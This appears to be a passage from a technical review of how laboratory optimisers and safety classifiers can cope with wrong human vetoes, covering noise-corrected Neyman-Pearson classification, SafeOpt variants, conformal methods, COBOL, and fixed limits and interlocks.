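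If 15% of the vetoes are false, that cut-off passes 13.8% of the vetoed experiments, because the falsely vetoed ones have high scores. To reduce this to 5%, the laboratory has to raise the cut-off to 2.52, where the classifier passes only 0.6% of true hazards but blocks 70% of safe experiments. About nine tenths of the vetoed experiments that still pass are safe, so the 5% cap mostly restricts safe experiments rather than hazardous ones.

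Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating the gap between the share of vetoed experiments that pass and the share of hazards that pass. Let m₀ be the share of vetoes that are correct and m₁ the share of approvals that are missed vetoes. For a cut-off c, let F_V(c) and F_A(c) be the shares of vetoed and approved experiments that score below c. The gap is

D(c) = [(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)] × [F_V(c) − F_A(c)].

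Everything in the second bracket comes from the noisy labels. In the example, m₀ is 85% and m₁ is 15%, so the first bracket is 0.214. At a cut-off of 1.645, 86.2% of vetoed experiments and 45.0% of approved ones score below c, so D is 8.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 13.8% gives 5%, and the laboratory can return to the original cut-off.

The full algorithm splits the vetoes into three parts and the approvals into two:

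1. It trains the classifier on one part of each.
2. It scores a second part of the vetoes, and these scores become the possible cut-offs.
3. It uses the remaining vetoes and approvals to estimate D at each possible cut-off.
4. For each cut-off, it takes an upper limit on the share of vetoed experiments that pass, subtracts D, and picks the lowest cut-off for which the result is within the cap.

Yao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data and on 4,601 emails after corrupting some of the labels. With a random forest as the classifier, the correction reduced the second kind of error on the emails from 15% to 12%. They had allowed the rate of the more serious error to exceed its 10% cap in up to 10% of repetitions, and it did so in 8% of 1,000 repetitions.

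In these tests, at least 90% of the labels in the more serious class were correct, but in the running example only 32% of the vetoes are correct. With 140 vetoes, each third would contain about 47, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% cap. The first bracket in the formula would be 2.15, and the correction alone would have a standard error of roughly 15 percentage points. A laboratory with many false vetoes would therefore need thousands of vetoes before it could use this method.

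### Why the correction needs an underestimate of the noise

The algorithm needs values for m₀ and m₁. Overestimating the noise is much worse than underestimating it, because the laboratory then subtracts too much and sets the cut-off too low. In the bell-curve example, if the laboratory assumes that 20% of vetoes are false when the true figure is 15%, the cut-off falls to 1.32 and 9.3% of hazards pass instead of 5%. If it assumes that 10% of vetoes are false and every approval is correct, the cut-off is 2.10 and only 1.8% of hazards pass. The classifier then blocks 54% of safe experiments, which is still better than the 70% it blocks with no correction.

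Yao and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. In the results below, each run used 2,000 labels per class, and 5% of the labels in each class were wrong. The cap was 10%, and the algorithm was supposed to stay within it in at least 90% of runs.

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Runs that exceeded the cap | Second error, equivalent to blocking safe experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 46% | 17% |
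| 5% (correct) | 9% | 20% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 0% (no correction) | 0% | 27% |

More data made the overestimate more harmful. With only 200 labels per class, assuming 7% noise led to violations in 14% of runs. Extra labels shrink the algorithm's safety margin for random variation but don't correct the error in the assumed noise.

An estimate that is right on average doesn't solve the problem, because it is too high about half the time. When Yao and colleagues drew their values of m₀ and m₁ from bell curves centred on the true values, the classifier exceeded its cap in about 20% of runs. More data didn't lower that rate, even though the estimates became more precise. With Liu and Tao's estimator, the classifier exceeded its cap in up to 96% of runs.

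The algorithm therefore needs lower bounds on the noise rates, which Yao and colleagues expect experts to supply. A laboratory could estimate the false-veto rate by resubmitting experiments known to be safe, then use the bottom of the confidence interval as the lower bound. For the missed-veto rate, it can always use zero as the lower bound.

The corrected loss from earlier in this section is no substitute, because it optimizes overall accuracy without regard to the cap. In the same simulations, classifiers trained with it exceeded the cap in 99% of runs with 200 labels per class and in 13% with 2,000, even when the true noise levels were supplied.

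The correction also assumes that false vetoes are a random sample of safe experiments, but reviewers are more likely to veto a safe experiment that looks dangerous. Suppose the wrongly vetoed experiments in the bell-curve example have scores centred on 1 instead of 2, and nothing else changes. The correction then subtracts too much, and about 12% of hazards pass even though the cap is set at 5%. Without the correction, 2.7% would pass. A laboratory that suspects its false vetoes are mostly borderline cases may be safer leaving the noise uncorrected and accepting more blocked experiments.

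### Estimating the noise and the classifier together

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* presents a 2026 method that needs no prior figures for the noise. It assumes instead that the hazard probability follows a particular kind of curve:

η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ − β·g(x))),

where g(x) is a list of features, such as temperature and dose, and training finds the numbers γ and β. This curve rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so the veto probability follows the same S shape between a and 1 − b.

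The curve's shape can distinguish between explanations that otherwise fit equally well. In the earlier archive, veto probabilities ranged from 10% to 50%. The curve should flatten as it approaches 50% if reviewers miss half of all hazards, but should still be rising steeply there if they miss only a tenth.

The method fits the curve by alternating between two steps. First, it uses its current estimates to calculate the probability that each experiment is hazardous, given the experiment's settings and label. Second, it uses these probabilities as fractional labels to recalculate a and b and refit the curve. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so the paper recommends trying several starting points.

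In a simulation with 1,000 labels per class, the method passed 5.1% of the serious class, against a cap of 5%, and wrongly blocked 28% of the other class. Yao and colleagues' algorithm blocked 40% when given the true noise levels and 57% when given only bounds on them. A classifier trained without correcting for noise blocked 53%, so the bounds did not help at that sample size.

This method has a weaker guarantee. In any given run, the share of hazards that pass can slightly exceed the cap, by at most an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. The guarantee also depends on the assumed curve. When the simulated data didn't follow that curve, between 6.0% and 6.3% of the serious class passed in one set of tests, and five times as much data barely reduced the excess over the cap. The paper suggests combining its noise estimates with Yao and colleagues' stricter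 way of choosing the cut-off, which would restore the stronger guarantee if the assumed curve is right.

### When missed vetoes cluster

All these methods assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on an experiment's settings once its true class is fixed. For the cap, it is possible to calculate what happens when that assumption fails. Divide the hazards into regions. Let region i contain a share pᵢ of all hazards, let reviewers miss a fraction bᵢ of them, and let the classifier pass a fraction rᵢ. To keep the calculation simple, suppose there are no false vetoes. The share of vetoed experiments that pass is then

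Σ pᵢ(1 − bᵢ)rᵢ / Σ pᵢ(1 − bᵢ),

whereas the laboratory wants to limit the share of all hazards that pass, Σ pᵢrᵢ.

If reviewers miss the same fraction of hazards everywhere, 1 − bᵢ cancels and the two shares are equal. Vetoes missed at random therefore make the sample of hazards smaller without distorting it. If reviewers missed half of the 50 hazards at random, the cap would still be valid, but the laboratory would have only 25 vetoes for calibration and would need a larger archive to reach 59 vetoes.

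If reviewers miss every hazard in one region, that region's term disappears from the first formula, and the classifier can pass every hazard there without affecting the measured rate. Suppose the region contains 10% of all hazards and the laboratory caps the pass rate at 5% on the vetoes it has. The true share of hazards that pass could be 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14.5%, and within the region it could be 100%. Collecting more vetoes from the same reviewers doesn't help, because none will come from that region.

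A few vetoes in the region help only slightly. If reviewers catch 10% of the hazards in the region and 90% of the hazards elsewhere, the region supplies 1.2% of the vetoes. The classifier could still pass every hazard in the region and meet the 5% cap, while its true miss rate would be about 13%.

If the laboratory knew bᵢ for each region, it could weight each veto by 1/(1 − bᵢ) to restore the right proportions. In the last example, a veto from the neglected region would count nine times as much as one from elsewhere. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses a closely related problem, in which the known positive cases are a biased sample and every other case is unlabelled. According to the paper, existing methods must either estimate such probabilities case by case or make restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose. It proposes a more general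 assumption. Weighting fails where reviewers never veto, because the weight is infinite and there are no vetoes to apply it to.

To cover such a region, the laboratory must calibrate with independently confirmed hazards, as it does when it plants them. An overall cap would still let the classifier do badly on a rare kind of hazard if it did well on the common ones. Enforcing a separate 5% cap on each of ten kinds, with 95% confidence for each, would take at least 590 confirmed hazards.

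## How can safe Bayesian optimisation be made to tolerate wrong vetoes?

A wrong label can do more damage in an optimiser than in a classifier, because the optimiser also uses it to choose the next experiment. One wrong label can make SABRE discard the true safety rule, and one missed veto can make SafeOpt permanently certify a point as safe. A more tolerant optimiser needs a model that allows for wrong labels.

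### A classifier that expects flipped labels

A Gaussian process classifier gives each experiment x a hidden score g(x), which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function, S(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) uses such a classifier to predict which experiments in a self-driving laboratory will fail. If the classifier learned from vetoes instead, S(g) would be the probability of a veto, so an experiment with a score of 7 would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of approval. A single mistaken approval of that experiment would be so improbable under the model that learning from it would sharply lower the scores of that experiment and similar ones.

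To allow for reviewers' errors, let S(g) be the hazard probability and write the probability of a veto as

P(veto | g) = a(1 − S(g)) + (1 − b)S(g).

With both error rates at 10%, the probability of approval is at least 10%, however high the score is. The model can therefore treat a surprising approval as a likely mistake and change its estimate only slightly.

The effect is easiest to calculate for one setting that several reviewers judge independently. Each veto multiplies the odds of a hazard by (1 − b)/a, and each approval multiplies them by b/(1 − a). In the running example, these factors are 9 and 1/9, and the starting probability of a hazard is 5%.

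| Decisions on one setting | Hazard probability |
|---|---|
| One approval | 0.6% |
| Two approvals | 0.06% |
| One veto | 32% |
| One veto, one approval | 5% |
| One veto, two approvals | 0.6% |
| Three vetoes, one approval | 81% |

The last row matches the earlier example in which a chemist missed the hazard at a dose of 7 and three colleagues vetoed it. SafeOpt kept the dose's certificate, but an optimiser that recalculated its safe set from this model every round would withdraw it. False vetoes can also be reversed. Two more approvals bring a vetoed setting from 32% to 0.6%, and they take only the reviewers' time because nobody has to run the experiment.

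The laboratory has to supply a and b. The cautious choice is a high b and a low a, which gives approvals less weight and vetoes more. Suppose reviewers miss 5 of 50 planted hazards. Their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. With b = 22%, one approval leaves a hazard probability of 1.3%, so a laboratory with a 1% cut-off would need a second approval.

The model protects against both errors if reviewers err independently, but shared errors make it overconfident. Suppose half of the 10% missed-veto rate comes from a blind spot that all reviewers share. After two approvals, the probability of a hazard is then 0.34% instead of 0.06%, and a third approval doesn't lower it. A designer can include the blind spot in the likelihood, but has to estimate its size from outside evidence, such as accidents at other laboratories.

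Predictions from a Gaussian process classifier have no exact formula, so Hickman and colleagues approximate them with a simpler distribution, fitted as closely as possible to the true one. Flipped labels make this harder because an isolated veto could mean either a small hazardous region or a mistake. The approximation may capture one explanation and understate the other. Their tests used the standard likelihood and correct labels.

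### When SafeOpt's guarantee holds

Another approach keeps SafeOpt's numerical scores and makes the algorithm more tolerant of bad measurements. SafeOpt's guarantee requires confidence intervals of the correct width. That width depends on the function norm, which measures how large and uneven the safety function is relative to the chosen Gaussian process. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive an upper limit for this norm from realistic knowledge of an experiment.

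They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times per function. The table's last column gives the quality of the final setting as a percentage of the best possible.

| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, intervals of 2 standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
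| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

SafeOpt was safe when the assumed norm was correct or too high, but it then often failed to explore at all. LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, doesn't need the norm. It requires a limit L on how fast the safety score can change and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After measuring a score y at x, it adds a setting x′ to the safe set if

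y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the settings and h is the safety threshold. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to x′, so x′ must be safe. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next. A poor model can therefore waste experiments but cannot cause an unsafe one. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well, although it did in their tests.

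These limits suit a thermometer's errors much better than a reviewer's. In the dose example, the laboratory recorded 2.5 for each approval, but the true score at a dose of 7 was −1. A missed veto there is an error of 3.5, so E has to be at least 3.5. An approval then guarantees only that the true score is at least −1, which isn't enough to certify even the approved dose as safe. Recording a different score for approvals doesn't help, because the error from a missed veto is always larger than the recorded score. With E large enough to cover missed vetoes, LoSBO would stay safe but would never try a dose outside its seed set.

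A laboratory can prevent missed vetoes from enlarging the safe set by letting only physical measurements add settings to it and using vetoes only to remove them. A missed veto then does no harm if the instruments measure the relevant hazard, because the measurements have already certified every setting in the set. False vetoes still block safe experiments.

### Errors that a laboratory can sample

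LoSBO needs a fixed limit on measurement error, which some instruments don't have. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only that the error can be randomly sampled. The errors may occasionally be very large, and their typical size may vary with the setting.

In each round, the algorithm draws a number of sample errors, called scenarios, and takes the largest as its error limit for that round. It draws enough samples that the next real error will probably be below the limit. With the chosen precision and one function to learn, this takes 71 samples in the first round and 171 in the 200th. The algorithm then widens SafeOpt's confidence intervals to match these limits. It still needs the function norm, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impossible to obtain in practice.

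When the errors were small and uniform, Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm performed about as well as standard safe optimisation. When the errors grew with the setting and were occasionally extreme, only the standard method tried an unsafe setting. The algorithm also tuned two controller settings of a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without an unsafe trial. Tokmak and colleagues have not proved that the search always finishes.

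A laboratory could sample reviewers' errors by planting known hazards. But if reviewers miss 10% of them, 71 samples will almost certainly include a missed veto, and the error limit will be at least as large as that mistake. Repeated approvals wouldn't help either, because the intervals allow for every error pointing in the same direction and so never become much narrower than the error limit on either side. This makes the method robust to reviewers who share a bias, as long as the samples include their mistakes. But with scores like those in the dose example, it would, like LoSBO, certify almost nothing.

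### Rare errors of any size

Wrong vetoes leave most labels right and a few completely wrong, unlike ordinary measurement noise. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2026) designed an optimiser, RCGP-UCB, for data like this. They assume a limit on the number of corrupted measurements but not on the size of the corruptions.

RCGP-UCB compares each measurement with a reference prediction. If the gap is below a limit, the measurement gets full weight. If the gap exceeds the limit by an amount e, the optimiser multiplies the assumed noise variance by 1 + (e/c)², where c controls how quickly the weight declines. For example, a measurement 3c beyond the limit is treated as though its noise variance were ten times larger. In one version, the reference prediction is always zero. In the other, it comes from a second, more stable model, so that corrupted data cannot easily distort it.

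Without corruptions, both versions have the same theoretical performance as the standard optimiser. With corruptions, the first still approaches the best setting if their number grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of experiments, T. For 1,000 experiments, the fourth root is about 5.6, although the theory allows for an unspecified constant multiplier. The running example has 100 wrong decisions. More importantly, with a fixed error rate, the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to T, which is faster than the theory allows. In Ezzerg and colleagues' experiments, the method still worked well with about the cube root of T corruptions, which is more than the theory covers.

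One of those experiments resembles a series of false vetoes. The optimiser tuned two training settings of an image classifier over 140 rounds, and simulated crashes occurred in the earliest rounds regardless of the settings. Each crash counted as a score of −2, whereas accuracy normally lies between 0 and 1. The standard optimiser often avoided good settings because of these crashes. RCGP-UCB gave the crashes little weight and found better settings.

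Ignoring the crashes was right because they were unrelated to the settings. In a laboratory, however, a correct veto on a small hazardous region surrounded by approvals would look as anomalous as a false one, and RCGP-UCB would give both little weight. RCGP-UCB also has no safe set, so nothing stops it from trying the hazardous settings. The weighting rule might still be useful inside a safe optimiser if it applied only to surprising approvals. It would then guard against isolated missed vetoes while keeping every veto at full weight.

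### Capping the share of unsafe trials

Conformal prediction methods use past errors to set a margin for future predictions, without assuming a particular model of the data. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies them to SafeOpt. The resulting algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, allows some unsafe trials but keeps their share below a chosen cap, even if its model of the safety function is wrong.

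SAFE-BOCP keeps a tally that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. As the tally rises, the algorithm widens its confidence intervals, which shrinks the safe set. Once the tally reaches 1, only the seed settings remain in the set. These are known to be safe, so trying them lowers the tally and allows the search to resume. The cap follows from this rule and requires no assumption about the shape of the safety function.

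In a 50-round test with a 30% cap on the share of unsafe trials, Zhang and colleagues gave SAFE-BOCP and SafeOpt the same wrong assumption about how smooth the functions were. SafeOpt exceeded the cap for a long stretch, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below it. SAFE-BOCP also found a slightly better setting, reaching 97.5% of the best possible value compared with SafeOpt's 94.5%.

A cap that sounds strict may be very loose where hazards are rare. In the running example, 5% of proposals are hazardous, so a laboratory that ran all 1,000 without review would meet a 5% cap. With review, only 0.6% of approved experiments are hazardous.

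The guarantee also depends on where the safety feedback comes from. Suppose a laboratory counts each veto as an unsafe trial. Vetoed experiments never run, so they cannot hurt anyone. The hazardous experiments that reviewers fail to veto do run, but the laboratory counts them as safe. The cap would therefore limit how often the optimiser proposes experiments that reviewers reject, but not how often hazardous experiments run.

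False vetoes can stop the search. If reviewers veto 10% of safe experiments, they will also veto about 10% of the seed settings they see. With a 5% cap, the tally then keeps rising after the algorithm has returned to the seed settings, so the algorithm never resumes the search.

Zhang and colleagues have a version for noisy safety measurements, which counts a trial as unsafe unless its score clears the threshold by a margin. They set the margin so that the algorithm will probably count every unsafe trial. For 90% confidence over 25 rounds, each unsafe trial can have at most a 0.42% chance of passing as safe. A wider margin can achieve this for a numerical measurement such as temperature, but a yes-or-no decision has no score to apply a margin to, and reviewers in the running example miss 10% of unsafe trials.

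Measured outcomes are better feedback than vetoes. But if only one hazardous run in ten causes a visible incident, a 1% cap on incidents could allow about 10% of runs to be hazardous.

### Flagging settings that resemble past errors

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels directly. A person watches a robot, often in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at which each run stopped, and later warns whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a stored state.

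To choose r, the system measures how far each stored state is from its nearest neighbour among the others. If future errors come from the same source as past ones, a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of these distances, so the system can pick an r that catches, on average, at least 95% of future errors. The 95% guarantee needs at least 19 stored errors, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. The method warned when a drone was about to miss a gate, and it made another drone's flights safer in tests of 30 flights over six navigation tasks.

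The guarantee covers true safety only if the observer stops every unsafe run, which Feldman and colleagues assume. This is reasonable for some rules, such as keeping a drone from flying faster than a person nearby finds comfortable, because that person's judgement is the right standard. For a chemical hazard, the guarantee covers only what reviewers recognise. The system could miss every case of a hazard that nobody recognises, as could a cap calibrated on vetoes.

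False vetoes can weaken the guarantee too. In the running example, a system that catches 95% of vetoed experiments may miss 7 of the 140. If all 7 were among the 45 correct vetoes, the system would miss 16% of those. This could happen if the 95 false vetoes involved nearly identical experiments with one harmless reagent. Those experiments would be very close together, so the system would choose a small r, and unusual hazards would fall outside it.

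The guarantee also applies to the robot's original behaviour, but an optimiser that avoids the flagged region will make different errors from those in the archive. It may even move towards the gaps, as Thind and colleagues' experiments with simulated chemical plants showed.

### COBOL and the freedom to ignore an expert

COBOL, Xu and colleagues' algorithm for working with human experts, allows for the possibility that the expert is wrong about everything. It learns from the expert's labels of whether an experiment is worth running, and uses them to speed up the search without relying on them completely.

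Each round, COBOL generates two candidates. One comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation and ignores the expert. The other comes from a score that combines the predicted result with a model of the expert's opinion. COBOL prefers the second candidate if it passes two checks:

- its most optimistic predicted result is at least as good as a cautious estimate of the best result available;
- the model's uncertainty about the first candidate is no more than η times its uncertainty about the second, where η is a trust setting that is 3 by default (and unrelated to the hazard probability).

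If both checks pass and the expert's opinion is still unclear, COBOL asks for a label and generates new candidates if the label is a rejection. If either check fails, it runs the first candidate without asking.

Xu and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee, meaning that even deliberately bad advice can worsen the guaranteed rate of progress by at most a constant factor. They also prove that requests for labels become rarer over time. On a standard test function, COBOL was faster than ordinary optimisation when the advice was good and about as fast when it was random or reversed.

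The researchers then tested COBOL on four battery-design tasks with four experts. Each expert labelled 50 random designs per task, and a model fitted to those labels supplied the answers to COBOL's queries. In the two tasks with familiar materials, COBOL did better than ordinary optimisation and three earlier methods for using expert advice. In the two with new materials, the experts' own choices did worse than random ones, and COBOL matched ordinary optimisation.

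This protects well against experts wrongly vetoing candidates as unpromising. If an expert dismisses the best electrolyte, COBOL can still test it, and overriding a veto of this kind wastes an experiment at worst.

The same rule would be dangerous with safety vetoes. The second check compares uncertainties, and a region that reviewers keep vetoing stays uncertain because nobody runs experiments there, while uncertainty in the approved region shrinks with every run. Once the ratio exceeds 3, COBOL can run an experiment in the vetoed region without review. Fewer requests for labels would also be a drawback, since a rare hazard might first appear after the requests had stopped.

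Xu and colleagues don't propose using COBOL this way, and they say they don't treat the expert's belief as a constraint. A laboratory could still benefit from it by asking reviewers separately whether a candidate is promising and whether it is safe. COBOL would learn from the answers about promise, and a safety veto would block either candidate.

### Learning from real failures

For some constraints, a laboratory can learn from failed experiments instead of vetoes. The model in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, described earlier, does this and also estimates the threshold between success and failure from the data. A four-legged robot using this method learned to jump higher than engineers had managed through manual tuning.

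The method assumes that every label is correct. A failure at a setting rules out any value there on the successful side of the threshold, and a success rules out any value on the failing side. This would be a poor way to store vetoes, because no number of approvals could override a false veto. It also handles intermittent hazards badly. If a setting causes an incident in 10% of runs, its first run will probably be clean, and the model will treat the setting as successful. A later incident at the same setting would contradict the model outright.

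Hickman and colleagues study constraints where a failed experiment returns no measurement, as when chemists cannot make a proposed molecule. They compared ways of combining an experiment's predicted result with its predicted chance of failure. They tested these on artificial functions and on two realistic problems, finding stable perovskites (a class of crystalline materials) and designing cancer-drug candidates that chemists can synthesise.

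On average, strategies that balanced the two predictions produced more valid experiments than simple strategies, such as giving each failure the worst score seen so far, and found the best result at least as quickly. The simple strategies were competitive when only a small part of the search space failed.

In both projects, a failure is inconvenient rather than catastrophic, and the robot's first trial is at a random setting. For a constraint like a clogged tube, letting the robot run trials that may fail is an attractive alternative to human review, because it removes false vetoes and each failure corrects the model. It can't replace review where a failure means a fire or a toxic release.

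Where reviewers remain necessary, the classifier with flipped labels can also use outcomes. An unmistakable incident shows that a setting is hazardous, whatever the reviewers decided. A clean run multiplies the odds of a hazard by 1 − s, where s is the chance that a hazardous run causes a visible incident. With s = 10%, it takes 21 independent clean runs to lower the odds as much as one approval does in the running example. Enough clean runs could outweigh false vetoes on similar experiments, though getting a single approval from a reliable reviewer takes much less effort.

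### Limits that no label can open

All these methods leave some risk from a hazard that neither the reviewers nor the model recognises. A laboratory can reduce this risk by setting fixed limits, which the optimiser applies before any learned safe set. An experiment may run only if it falls within both the limits and the learned safe set, so learning can only narrow the range that the limits permit.

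In the dose example, a missed veto at 7 led SafeOpt to certify every dose up to 8, although the true limit was 6. With a fixed limit of 6.5, the software could never have proposed a dose of 7, and it could have proposed hazardous doses only between 6 and 6.5. A fixed limit requires no assumption about how often reviewers err, but somebody has to know where to set it, which is difficult when the danger comes from an unusual combination of ordinary settings.

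An interlock can help with those combinations because it responds to what happens during the run. For example, it might cut the heating and stop the pumps when the reactor passes a set temperature. If no reviewer knows that a particular solvent is dangerous above 80 °C, every approval and every model trained on those approvals will share the mistake, but the temperature sensor doesn't depend on that knowledge.

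In the running example, reviewers approve five hazardous experiments per 1,000 proposals. If each has a 10% chance of an incident, the expected number of incidents is 0.5. An interlock that stopped 95% of incidents would reduce this to 0.025. The laboratory needs to test whether the interlock acts soon enough, since a runaway reaction can keep heating up after the heater is off. Each kind of hazard also needs its own sensor.

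When an interlock stops a dangerous run, it reveals a missed veto before an accident happens. The software should record the stop as a hazard and withdraw the certificate for similar settings. It should not raise the interlock's limit, even if reviewers have approved many experiments near it. The laboratory should therefore keep the limit in a separate controller that the optimiser cannot change.

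Fixed limits can also be wrong. A limit that is too strict acts as a false veto on safe experiments beyond it, and the optimiser cannot correct it by learning. Engineers should therefore review the limits from time to time, using heat measurements and small-scale trials.
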